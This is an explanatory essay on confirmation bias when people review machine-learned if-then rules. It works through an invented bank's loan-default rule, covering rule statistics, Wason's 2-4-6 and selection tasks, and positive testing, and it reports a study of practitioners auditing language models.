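# Confirmation bias in the review of machine-learned decision rules

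## What a learned decision rule is and what its reviewer checks

A learned decision rule is a statement that an algorithm extracts from data, such as "if these conditions hold, then predict this outcome." *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing demand for readable models in healthcare, criminal justice and finance. Rules suit these fields because practitioners and experts can examine the logic and confirm or improve it before anyone relies on it.

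Reviewers usually know the subject and so have opinions about it, such as a credit officer's views on who repays loans or a physician's on who falls ill. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in a way that unduly favours what one already believes. It can affect which cases a reviewer looks up, how she reads the statistics beside the rule, and whether she accepts the rule. It is a separate question whether the if-then form makes this effect larger or smaller than another presentation of the same model would.

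### The parts of a rule

Take an invented bank with records of 1,000 past loans, 200 of which ended in default. An algorithm has searched the records and returned this rule: if a missed payment and a temporary contract, then default. The "if" part holds two conditions, and a loan must meet both. The "then" part holds the predicted outcome. (Computer scientists also call the two parts the antecedent and the consequent, or the body and the head.)

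| | Defaulted | Repaid | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and temporary contract | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All other loans | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| All loans | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 100 loans in the top row are the covered cases. Twenty of them are exceptions, because they meet the conditions but the borrowers repaid. The 120 defaults in the second row are missed cases, which the rule does not predict.

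Rule-learning software commonly prints two numbers with each rule, its confidence and its support. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) gives the usual definitions. Let *a* be the number of covered cases with the predicted outcome, *b* the number of exceptions and *N* the number of all cases. Confidence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 80/100, or 80%. It is a property of the rule, not a measure of how sure a person feels. Support is *a*, here 80 loans, or as a share *a*/*N*, which is 8%. The software often leaves out the base rate, the share of all loans that defaulted, although the other two numbers mean little without it. Here the base rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so the covered loans defaulted four times as often as loans in general.

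Support is easy to confuse with the number of covered cases, which is 100 loans, or 10%. Kliegr and colleagues confuse the two in their review. Their definition counts only correct predictions, but in a worked example with 100 matching films, 80 of them correctly predicted, they give the support as 100. Elsewhere in the review they treat support as the counterpart of the base rate, but the base rate does not depend on the rule and would still be 20% if the bank stopped using the rule.

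### How an algorithm finds a rule

Many learners build a rule one condition at a time. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) describes one such procedure. The learner starts with an empty "if" part, which covers every case, then tries every possible condition on every attribute and keeps the one that gives the best rule. For a numerical attribute such as income, it places the candidate cut-offs halfway between neighbouring values in the data. It keeps adding conditions this way, then prunes the rule by deleting conditions until any further deletion would make the rule worse or only one condition is left. The designer chooses the formula that defines "best". Most such formulas balance the number of cases behind a rule against its confidence, because a learner can nearly always raise confidence by narrowing the rule to a handful of favourable cases.

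To find more than one rule, the learner sets aside the cases the last rule covered and searches the rest. At the invented bank, it would set aside the 100 covered loans and search the remaining 900, which include 120 defaults. Later rules therefore rest on less and less data, as *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) points out, so a reviewer should expect less evidence for rules near the bottom of the output. RIPPER, a 1995 algorithm that is still a standard point of comparison, guards against over-specific rules by simplifying them on a separate portion of the data.

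In association rule mining, the analyst sets a minimum confidence and a minimum support, and the software returns every rule that reaches both. A person then has to choose from the list, which can be very long and have many near-duplicates.

### Single rules, rule sets and trees

Rules are seldom used alone, and what a rule means depends on the rules used with it. In a decision list, the first rule that covers a case decides it, so the fifth rule applies only if none of the first four did and its own conditions hold. A rule set has no order, so two of its rules may cover the same loan and predict opposite outcomes, and the system needs a way to resolve the conflict. A loan that no rule covers goes to a default rule, which always assigns the same outcome ("default" here has nothing to do with unpaid loans). In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of branching questions, each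 path from the root to an end point is a rule. Every case follows exactly one path, so no two rules conflict and no case is left uncovered.

Conflicts inside rule sets are common. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) examined rule sets built with Orange, an open-source data-mining library. They found that, on average, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. The figure was 99% for Boomer, a learner that combines many overlapping rules by design.

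Rule sets also commonly leave gaps, which are cases that no rule covers. Antony and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a dozen data sets and found that the rules from RIPPER covered only 31% of the test cases on average. Those from IDS, which was designed for readability, covered 35%. The default rule decided the rest. Even a reviewer who has carefully approved every rule in such a set has not examined the reasons for most of its decisions, because decisions made by default have no reasons to examine.

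### Rules that describe another model

People also use rules to describe models they cannot read directly, such as neural networks or random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees). *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025) distinguishes between rules learned from data and rules extracted from a trained model. Organisations extract rules to keep the accuracy of the opaque model and still have something a person can inspect.

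One way to get readable rules from an opaque model is to train a surrogate, a readable model that stands in for it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the surrogate learns from the opaque model's predictions instead of the observed outcomes. At the bank, the columns of the table would then read "model predicts default" and "model predicts repayment", and the table would not show what the borrowers actually did. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the model. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a small decision tree standing in for a boosted-tree model (one that adds up the output of many trees) reached a fidelity of 0.921, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A deeper tree would have come closer, but its rules would have been longer.

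### What the reviewer has to establish

The reviewer can check whether the rule holds in the data by counting. In the table, 80% of the loans that the loan rule covers defaulted, compared with 20% of all loans and about 13% of the loans it does not cover. The reviewer needs both rows because the rule would be worthless if 80% of all borrowers defaulted, even with the same 80 defaults among the loans it covers.

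A rule can pass that count and still contain a condition it does not need. To test whether "temporary contract" is needed, the reviewer has to drop it and count again among all loans with a missed payment. The table does not give this count, because it combines loans that meet only one condition with loans that meet neither. If confidence stayed at 80% without the contract condition, the bank would be singling out temporary workers needlessly.

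Logic alone is enough to show that some conditions are redundant. Siala and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a salary and an age over 10, where only adults can have a salary. A condition is also redundant if the cases it excludes fall under another rule with the same prediction, as happens when two neighbouring branches of a tree both end in "default". In classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the researchers found this second kind of redundancy in 175 of 196 trees, where it affected a third of the conditions on average. Their analysis ran out of time on 21 trees. They tested only whether removing a condition would change the predictions. A condition whose removal would change them can still add nothing to the rule's confidence, so the recount remains necessary.

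Old loans can only partly show how the rule will do on new ones. The learner picked this rule from a great many candidates because it did well on these records, and some candidates do well by luck. If a learner tries 2,000 worthless rules and keeps those that pass a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 100 will pass. The remedy is to repeat the count on loans that the learner did not use. This does not help if the bank later changes whom it lends to, or if temporary contracts become the norm among reliable borrowers. In those cases, the reviewer's knowledge of the business is more useful than any figure in the output.

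If the rule describes another model, the reviewer must also check whether it does so faithfully, and the familiar measures take on a different meaning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, notes that researchers may express the fidelity of a single rule as its precision, another word for confidence. Suppose a neural network predicts default for 95 of the bank's 100 covered loans. The rule's precision is then 95% as a description of the network but 80% as a statement about borrowers, and a reviewer whose screen shows only "precision" has to guess which figure she is looking at. Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely in practice. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) built surrogates for neural networks that predict quantities, and in several cases a surrogate with high fidelity predicted the real outcomes worse than a plain linear model trained directly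 on the data.

Agreement on predictions does not guarantee agreement on reasons either. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of describing random forests, and in classification the method with the best overall benchmark results was not the one whose use of variables was closest to the forest's. So a surrogate rule that includes temporary contracts does not prove that the opaque model uses contract type. The model might instead rely on the borrower's age, which tends to go along with contract type. A fidelity score such as 0.921 measures agreement only on a finite set of sampled points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee that surrogate and model agree on every possible input.

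Rules that explain one prediction at a time raise a similar difficulty. Anchors, a well-known method for generating such rules, produces conditions meant to suffice for a given prediction. Siala and colleagues generated such rules for four models trained on records from Lending Club, an American loan platform. Depending on the model, between 1% and 9% of the pairs of rules with opposite predictions could apply to the same loan, so at least one rule in each of those pairs must be wrong about the model for that loan.

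### Prior belief and confirmation bias

Reviewers also check whether a rule fits what they already know, even if nobody has told them to. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, treat this as a proper part of interpretability and call it justifiability. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's prior knowledge. They give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is easy to read and apply, but anyone who knows about weather should distrust it. Such domain knowledge catches coding errors and sampling accidents that the statistics may not reveal.

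A reviewer can therefore hold a prior belief without being biased. A credit officer who has handled thousands of loans has evidence of her own, and she would be foolish to ignore it when she reviews a rule. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much weight such a belief should get relative to new data. Confirmation bias is giving the belief more weight than that. Psychologists look for it in how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it, although some use the term only for the search.

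Suppose the officer is convinced that temporary workers are bad risks. To check the loan rule, she pulls a few files, all from the 80 borrowers who defaulted. Her search is biased if her belief led her to those files, though looking at cases where a rule predicts the outcome, known as a positive test, can be perfectly sensible. When she does come across some of the 20 exceptions, she shows biased interpretation by attributing them to luck or help from relatives without asking whether bad luck might explain some of the defaults. A month later, when a colleague asks her about the rule, she remembers the defaults more readily than the repaid loans, which is biased memory.

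The loan rule fits the data well, so the officer would be right to accept it as a summary of past loans, though for poor reasons. Acceptance alone does not reveal confirmation bias. To detect it, a researcher has to compare how people treat a belief-consistent rule, which agrees with their prior beliefs, with how they treat a rule that has the same numbers but contradicts those beliefs.

Kliegr and colleagues set out to connect this psychology with rule learning, and knew of no earlier discussion of cognitive biases in the interpretation of machine-learning results. They review twenty biases and related effects, and for each they describe findings from psychology, reason about how it would affect someone reading learned rules, and suggest a remedy. They predict that confirmation bias will lead an analyst with a prior hypothesis to "cherry pick" the rules that agree with it and disregard those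 that do not. They add that some learners output contradictory rules, which makes cherry-picking easier. The overlaps that Siala and colleagues later counted suggest that such opportunities are frequent.

The prediction fits some kinds of review better than others. Kliegr and colleagues distinguish between analysts who select interesting rules from a long list and analysts who approve a complete model. Cherry-picking is a danger mainly for those who select rules. A reviewer who accepts or rejects a single rule has no list to choose from, so her bias would have to affect which cases she checks and how she interprets the numbers.

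The review draws these claims from studies of other tasks, not from measurements on learned rules, and its authors state that the links to rule learning rest mostly on their own experience in the field. They found no psychological study of cognitive biases that focused on machine learning, and they call for experiments to test their claims. Kliegr and Fürnkranz had already collected judgments of learned rules with Paulheim, but those experiments concerned the length and plausibility of rules and did not test whether people favour rules that match a prior hypothesis.

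## How reviewers choose cases to test a rule

A reviewer who has to approve a learned rule can rarely read every record behind it, so she looks up a few. The cases she picks determine which errors she can find. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since 1960, mostly with puzzles, and have disagreed about whether people choose badly.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 psychology students to discover a rule. Each student worked alone with an experimenter, who explained that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about how three numbers relate to one another. The student then wrote down three numbers and her reason for choosing them, and the experimenter told her whether they conformed. She could propose further sets, and all her earlier sets and answers stayed on her sheet. She was instructed to announce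 a rule only when she felt highly confident of it. If she was wrong, she continued until she found the right rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 students (21%) got it right on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers went up in twos, and one student never announced a rule.

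One 19-year-old proposed 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fit the rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the one before. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She offered two more versions of much the same idea before she tried 1-4-9 and found the rule, 17 minutes after starting.

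The student's first four sets could not have exposed her mistake. She guessed that the numbers must go up in twos, but the true rule is only that they go up, so every set that fits her guess also fits the rule and gets a "yes". To find the mistake, she needs a set that fits the rule but not her guess, such as 2-4-7. A set that fits neither, such as 6-4-2, gets a "no", which is consistent with her guess.

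The six successful students searched more widely. They tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and 21% of those sets received a "no". The students whose first announcement was wrong tried fewer than four on average, and only 4% of their sets received a "no".

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task does not look scientific. The "beliefs" in his experiment were only guesses, a few minutes old, about numbers on which nobody had an opinion. The experiment is good evidence of a habit in how people choose test cases, but it cannot show what a long-held conviction would add to that habit.

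### Positive and negative tests

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that many psychologists had misread results like Wason's. A positive test checks a case that should have the outcome if the hypothesis is right, and a negative test checks a case that should not. The students in Wason's experiment mostly ran positive tests. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, and Wason had deliberately built a task in which positive tests would mislead.

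Which tests could refute the same guess, "goes up in twos", depends on the hidden rule. If the hidden rule were "three even numbers", the positive test 1-3-5 would get a "no" and refute the guess. If it were "consecutive even numbers", the guess would be too broad, and only positive tests could refute it, because every set that breaks the guess also breaks the hidden rule. Klayman and Ha therefore separate two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": checking cases that the hypothesis excludes, and checking the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Both lead to the same cases in the 2-4-6 task, but not in general.

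Writers on machine learning have not always distinguished choosing cases that meet a rule's conditions from seeking evidence that confirms the rule. Kliegr and colleagues, who connect the 2-4-6 task with learned rules, describe the positive test strategy as examining evidence that confirms the hypothesis. But someone who picks a loan because it meets the rule's conditions does not yet know whether the borrower defaulted, and the loan may well be an exception to the rule.

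At the invented bank from the previous section, the loan rule predicts default for any borrower with a missed payment and a temporary contract. A reviewer can check the rule by choosing files that meet both conditions, files that don't, files of borrowers who defaulted, or files of borrowers who didn't.

| File the reviewer pulls | Error it can reveal | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| A loan that the rule covers (positive test) | An exception | 20/100, or 20% |
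| A loan that the rule does not cover (negative test) | A missed case | 120/900, or 13% |
| A loan that ended in default | A missed case | 120/200, or 60% |
| A loan that the borrower repaid | An exception | 20/800, or 2.5% |

The positive test strategy, as Klayman and Ha call it, includes the first and third rows. People who follow it look where they expect the outcome or know it occurred. Both habits serve the reviewer well at this bank, because pulling covered loans is the best way to find exceptions and pulling defaults is the best way to find missed cases. If she draws five defaults at random, she has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missed case. If she draws five loans from outside the rule, the chance is only about one half.

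A random sample of five covered loans will contain no exception about a third of the time, so even a fair positive test can leave a reviewer with too good an impression of the rule. The credit officer in the previous section pulled her files from the 80 covered borrowers who defaulted. Because she selected on both the conditions and the outcome, none of those files could have been an exception or a missed case, so she was not testing the rule.

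Klayman and Ha cite an unpublished experiment by Doherty and Falgout that recorded which cases people choose to keep. Participants saw a series of days, each with or without cloud seeding and with or without rain, and had to judge whether seeding brings rain. They could save any day to a computer for later reference. The most common choice was to save only the days with seeding, which correspond to covered loans. The second most common was to save those and the days when it rained without seeding, which correspond to missed cases. Few people saved the days with neither, although most statistical measures of association give those days as much weight as the others.

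### Which errors count against the rule

The loan rule predicts default for loans that meet its conditions and makes no prediction about other loans, so the only exceptions are loans that meet the conditions but do not default. Because the rule has a stated confidence of 80%, the reviewer has to expect some exceptions. She has reason to doubt the rule only if she finds clearly more than 20 exceptions per 100 loans that meet its conditions.

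The 120 missed cases count against the rule if she reads it as a full definition, meaning that these loans default and no others do. Wason's students had to find a full definition, so a narrow guess was wrong even though every set that fitted it also fitted the correct rule. Klayman and Ha note, in discussing a later card puzzle of Wason's called the selection task, that everyday "if" can mean either "if" or "if and only if".

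The appropriate reading depends on how the bank uses the rule. If the rule is one of several, another may predict the 120 defaults it misses. If it is used alone, with a fallback rule that predicts repayment for everyone else, the two together work as a full definition, and the bank will lend to all 120 of those borrowers.

One of the two errors can also do more harm than the other. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent applicant than about turning away a good one. She should check the people she judged competent. A doctor screening for a serious contagious disease should worry more about missed cases and recheck some of the patients who tested negative.

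Sometimes the outcomes needed to test a rule are not available. Klayman and Ha describe a university admissions panel that sees how its admitted students fare but not how the rejected ones would have done. A bank that refuses every applicant its loan rule covers will face the reverse problem. It will still see missed cases, because borrowers outside the rule will continue to default, but it will see no new exceptions, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The bank's old records on covered loans are then the only evidence of exceptions, and a reviewer should go through them before the rule comes into use.

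### When positive testing is efficient

Klayman and Ha defend positive testing by comparing how often each kind of test finds an error. Suppose another rule at the bank covers 200 loans, and 160 of them defaulted. The other 40 are exceptions. Since 200 loans defaulted in all, the rule also has 40 missed cases. The exceptions are among the 200 loans the rule covers and the missed cases are among the 800 it doesn't, so a positive test finds an error 20% of the time and a negative test 5% of the time.

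The same holds for any rule that covers as many cases as have the outcome. If *p* is the base rate, and also the share of cases the rule covers, then

chance of an exception = chance of a missed case × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Positive tests find errors more often whenever *p* is below one half. They find them four times as often at a base rate of 20%, and 99 times as often at 1%. Klayman and Ha argue that most hypotheses people seriously test concern such minority outcomes. Finding a missed case of a rare disease among people who seem to be at no risk, for example, would usually take a great many tests.

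The defence holds only if the outcome is in the minority and the rule covers about as many cases as have the outcome. The loan rule fails the second condition, because it covers 100 loans while 200 defaulted. When a rule covers too few cases, Klayman and Ha's analysis does not show which test is better in general, because that depends on the actual error rates. This limits the defence for learned rules in particular. When an algorithm builds a rule set piece by piece, each rule is meant to account for only some of the defaults, so many of the rules will cover fewer cases than have the outcome.

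Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, extended the defence to people who want to find the true rule among many candidates. They model the search as a game of twenty questions in which the player may ask only whether a particular case satisfies the hidden rule. Each answer eliminates the candidates that predicted the opposite. Suppose *N* candidates remain, all equally likely, of which *y* predict "yes" for the chosen case and *n* predict "no". The uncertainty that the player can expect to be left with is

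(*y* ln *y* + *n* ln *n*)/*N*.

This quantity is smallest when *y* and *n* are equal, so the ideal question splits the candidates in half.

A player who cannot list all the candidates cannot deliberately pick a case that fits half of them. If there are 32 candidates and each covers a tenth of all cases, a case picked at random will fit about three, so the answer will probably be "no" and will eliminate only those three. If the player instead picks a case that fits five candidates they have in mind, it will also fit about three of the other 27 by chance. That makes about eight in total, which is closer to the ideal of 16. Positive testing helps because it makes an uninformative "no" less likely.

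The argument assumes that the candidates cover, on average, fewer than half of all cases. Navarro and Perfors think this is usually true of the hypotheses people form, since ordinary categories are small (most animals are not dogs). The result also holds when the rules have exceptions. They calculated the curve for exception rates of up to 10%, and the best question still split the candidates evenly. The advantage shrinks as the player becomes aware of more of the remaining candidates, and a player who is aware of them all should ask the question that splits them evenly.

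Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, proved that if every hypothesis makes one definite prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing the predicted event is the optimal strategy both for gaining information and for maximizing the chance of refuting the hypothesis. The proof does not cover a rule with 80% confidence, because such a rule is not deterministic in this sense.

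### A condition that does no work

Positive testing fails when a rule contains an unnecessary condition. The bank's 900 uncovered loans split by payment record as follows.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, temporary contract | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Missed payment, permanent contract | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| No missed payment, either contract | 0 | 750 | 0% |

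Borrowers who missed a payment defaulted at the same rate whatever their contract, and nobody else defaulted, so the contract condition does not make the rule more accurate. Without it, the rule would be "if a missed payment, then default". Its confidence would still be 80%, but its support would rise from 80 loans to 200, and it would cover every default.

If the credit officer, who distrusts temporary workers, checks ten covered loans, she will find about eight defaults, all by people on temporary contracts. She may well feel that this confirms her suspicion, but she would have found about eight defaults whether or not the contract mattered. Reading the other 90 covered files would not help, because all of those borrowers have temporary contracts too, which leaves her nobody to compare them with.

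The exceptions among her files are no help either. Klayman and Ha's analysis of rules that cannot be perfect makes clear why. Some errors would remain even under the best possible rule, so an error is a sign of a faulty rule only to the extent that errors exceed this unavoidable level. They measure the value of a test by how far it can be expected to change the tester's belief that her rule is the best one:

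expected change = 2 × (*z* − *e*) × *P*.

Here *z* is the chance that the test finds an error, *e* is the chance that it would find one under the best possible rule, and *P* is the probability the tester gives to her rule being the best. With these two attributes, the best rule is the one without the contract condition. It is wrong about 50 of the 250 loans it covers, or 20%. The loan rule is also wrong about 20% of the loans it covers, so the difference is zero and positive tests provide no evidence of the fault. Among uncovered loans, the best rule makes no errors and the loan rule misses 13%. All the evidence against the contract condition therefore comes from uncovered loans, even though a covered loan is more likely to reveal an error.

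Choosing negative tests at random would still be wasteful. Of the 900 uncovered loans, 750 involve no missed payment, and the officer learns nothing about contracts from them. Wason had described a better test for his students, in which they proposed a set that resembled the earlier successes but broke the rule they were testing. He identified this with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference. For the loan rule, it means pulling loans with a missed payment and a permanent contract, four in five of which will be defaults. The analysis by Navarro and Perfors leads to the same files. If the officer is comparing the rule with and without the contract condition, these are the only loans for which the two versions give different predictions.

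One such default would show that the rule misses somebody, but permanent workers who missed a payment might still default much less often than temporary ones, so the officer has to compare the two rates. The officer could not reliably tell 80% from 60% with ten files from each group, so it is better to count all 150.

The reviewer could also have found the problem by examining known defaults. Every defaulter at the bank had missed a payment, and 60% of them had permanent contracts. A handful of their files would have suggested this pattern. The positive test strategy, as Klayman and Ha define it, includes examining known defaults, so her mistake here was to follow only half of it.

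### When positive testing is bias

Klayman and Ha regard positive testing as a default that people use when they lack specific information about a task or have too much to keep in mind. They add that people search more widely when they have plenty of tests available and are not under time pressure. On this account, a reviewer with no opinion about temporary workers would also begin with the covered loans and overlook the idle condition. Her search would be incomplete, but it would not be confirmation bias, because none of her beliefs had shaped it.

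The credit officer's search is biased if she would have searched differently for a rule she disliked. Suppose she receives a rule with identical figures that singles out permanent workers. If she again reads a few covered files and signs, her method is poor but she applies it evenly. If she now wants to know how temporary workers with a missed payment fared, her belief is affecting how thoroughly she searches. Neither Wason's experiment nor the cloud-seeding study includes such a comparison.

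The choice of question can also bias a search. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments by Snyder and Swann in which people interviewed a stranger to find out whether he was an extrovert. Many asked what he would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that similarly, so the answer seems to support extroversion either way. Klayman and Ha blame the uninformative question rather than positive testing, since "Do you enjoy parties?" is also a positive test and would separate the two groups. A covered loan is an uninformative test of the officer's belief about contracts for the same reason.

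There is some evidence that prior beliefs affect what people choose to test. In two of their experiments, Austerweil and Griffiths changed the prior probabilities of the hypotheses and found that this altered which ones people tested. This can be rational, because a likely hypothesis often deserves to be tested first. It becomes a problem if a reviewer finds the rival hypothesis, here that contract type is irrelevant, so unlikely that she never tests it.

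Rule reviewers may also have an advantage over Wason's students, because someone else has produced the rule. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis if they only had to assess it. Another group, who did the 2-4-6 task and so also had to come up with the hypothesis, used a different strategy. A third experiment suggested that people chose a strategy by balancing the logic of the task against the desirability of the possible outcomes. The advantage may therefore be smaller for a credit officer, who may care a good deal about how a rule on temporary workers turns out. If the rule matches her own opinion, it also may not feel like someone else's.

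### What people did when they audited models

Observations of people checking real models are closer to the reviewer's situation, although these models were not sets of if-then rules. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six practitioners from a large technology company look for failures in two commercial language models. Three audited a program from Microsoft's Azure service that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and the other three audited a question-answering system built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Each thought aloud while working for half an hour with a tool in which a language model suggested test cases. In the question-answering audit, the same model suggested the tests and powered the system being audited.

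The auditors behaved much like people in a rule-discovery task. They noticed a surprising failure, formed a hypothesis about when the model fails, and generated more cases to test it. Rastogi and colleagues report that confirmation bias was a significant challenge at this last step, because auditors sometimes did not look for cases that might prove them wrong. One auditor suspected the sentiment program of bias against Mormons and asked the tool for sentences that showed such bias. The researchers point out that the auditor should also have tried neutral sentences about Mormons, to see whether mentioning the group was enough to draw a negative label. Like the officer, the auditor examined cases in which two features occurred together and never varied one of them alone.

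Two auditors of the question-answering system were looking for failures in simple arithmetic and did not save the questions that the model answered correctly. Those correct answers are exceptions to the hypothesis "the model fails at arithmetic", and without them an auditor cannot tell whether the model fails nearly always or only occasionally.

These observations come from a handful of sessions, and the set-up encouraged some of the behaviour. Participants had instructions to find failures, so auditors who ignored successes were partly following them. The tool could also generate variations on the cases a user had already collected, which made it easy to collect more cases like them. Not all the auditors neglected successes. Those who tested the question-answering system saved, on average, about 21 tests that the model passed and about 20 that it failed.

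According to Rastogi and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues also saw people fit evidence to their existing hypotheses in *What did my AI learn?* (2022), a study of how data scientists make sense of model behaviour. Rastogi and colleagues did not measure their six auditors' prior beliefs or give them matched hypotheses that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. Some hypotheses arose during the session, from a failure the auditor had just seen. The one-sided searches in their study may therefore have come from prior conviction, the ordinary habit of positive testing or the instruction to find failures.

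## What the if-then form makes reviewers notice and miss

A reviewer may also choose files because of the rule's wording. An if-then statement mentions the cases it covers and the outcome it predicts, but not the exceptions or the missed cases. Psychologists have used the selection task, a card puzzle that Wason devised a few years after the 2-4-6 task, to study how this affects people's choices.

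### Four cards and four loan files

The participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 3 and 4. She has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Only an A with some other number would break the rule, so she should turn over the A, which may have the wrong number on its back, and the 4, which may have an A. The B and the 3 cannot break the rule, because it applies only to cards with an A, and a 3 can have any letter on its back.

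Most people turn over the A alone or the A and the 3. Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, tested a rule of this kind on 336 people online. The A and the 3 were chosen by 105 people, the A alone by 99, and the correct pair by 12 (4%). Success rates are often higher. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 104 experiments with abstract rules and found the correct pair in 19% of answers. They counted only the four standard answers, which raises the figure somewhat.

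The invented bank's version of the puzzle has four loan files. Two show whether the borrower met both conditions of the loan rule (a missed payment and a temporary contract) but not how the loan ended. The other two show only how the loan ended. The last column gives the share of participants who chose the corresponding card in the experiment by Stahl and colleagues.

| What the reviewer can see | Corresponding card | Can the file turn out to be an exception? | Chose the card |
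|---|---|---|---|
| The loan is covered | A | Yes | 72% |
| The loan is not covered | B | No | 17% |
| The borrower defaulted | 3 | No | 50% |
| The borrower repaid | 4 | Yes | 19% |

Only the file that the rule covers and the file for the repaid loan can reveal an exception to the rule. If reviewers chose files the way people choose cards in Wason's selection task, half of them would check the file for the defaulted loan and fewer than a fifth would check the one for the repaid loan.

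A single bad card is enough to refute the rule in the puzzle, but a rule with a confidence of 80% is expected to have exceptions. If the 80% is right, ten new covered loans will include at least one exception about 90% of the time and five or more only about 3% of the time, so five would be a reason for doubt. To check the 80%, the reviewer has to estimate the default rate among covered loans, so she needs covered files. She can find exceptions in repaid files, but she cannot learn from them how many covered borrowers defaulted. The correct answer to the puzzle is therefore not necessarily the best way to check a learned rule.

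### Matching bias

Wason attributed the usual choice to confirmation bias, meaning that people turn over the cards that could confirm the rule. The psychologist Jonathan Evans found a reason to doubt this. In 1973 he and Lynch gave people rules with a "not" in the "if" part, the "then" part or both, and found that people tended to choose the letter and number the rule mentioned, even when the rule negated them. Evans called this matching bias. His 1998 review, *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*, defines it as a tendency to see a case as relevant when its content matches the words of the rule.

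Only an A with a 3 would break the rule "if there is an A, then there is not a 3", so the correct cards to turn over are the A and the 3, which are also the two that the rule mentions. When Stahl and colleagues gave 300 people a rule of this form, 124 (41%) chose the correct pair, compared with 4% for the plain rule. The researchers had assigned people to the rules at random, so the difference is unlikely to be due to one group being better at logic. Anyone who wanted to confirm the negated rule should have turned over the A and the 4, and only ten people did.

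Matching can also lead people to turn over the wrong card. The A card cannot break the rule "if there is not an A, then there is a 3", yet a third of participants turned it over. Under the plain rule, only 17% turned over the letter that could not break it.

The usual error may therefore come from the wording of the rule rather than a wish to confirm it. It is less clear how the wording has this effect. Evans argued that people judge the relevance of each card separately and don't notice that a 4 bears on a rule about a 3. If so, the bias should disappear when the card reads "a number which is not 3". Evans, Clibbens and Rood reported in 1996 that it did, but only 32 people had seen such cards. Stahl and colleagues tried them on 1,274 people and found that the bias shrank by about a third.

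Stahl and colleagues prefer an explanation by Evans and Over, in which a "not" prompts people to test the opposite rule. Someone who reads "if A, then not 3" tests "if A, then 3" in the usual way, and so picks the A and the 3. Their statistical model described the answers well only after they added this step. Neither explanation involves a wish to confirm the rule.

### The usual choice as a search for information

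Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice may not be an error. On their account, people are trying to decide whether the rule holds or the two properties are unrelated, so they choose the cards likely to be most informative rather than look for a single card that breaks the rule. If the properties in the rule are rare, the 3 is a better choice than the 4.

The same reasoning applies to the loan rule. Suppose the reviewer pulls a defaulted file. If the rule's figures are right, the chance that the loan meets both conditions is 80/200, or 40%. If the conditions had nothing to do with default, it would be 10%, the share of all loans that meet them. Let *r* be the first chance and *u* the second. If the reviewer starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the information she can expect from the file is

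expected gain = *H*((*r* + *u*)/2) − (*H*(*r*) + *H*(*u*))/2,

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). The unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.

| File she pulls | What she looks up | Chance if the rule is right | Chance if unrelated | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Did the borrower default? | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
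| Defaulted | Is the loan covered? | 40% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Repaid | Is the loan covered? | 2.5% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Not covered | Did the borrower default? | 13% | 20% | 0.01 |

This measure ranks the files in the same order as popularity ranked the cards. A reviewer who pulls covered and defaulted files, as the card results suggest most people would, therefore chooses well by this measure.

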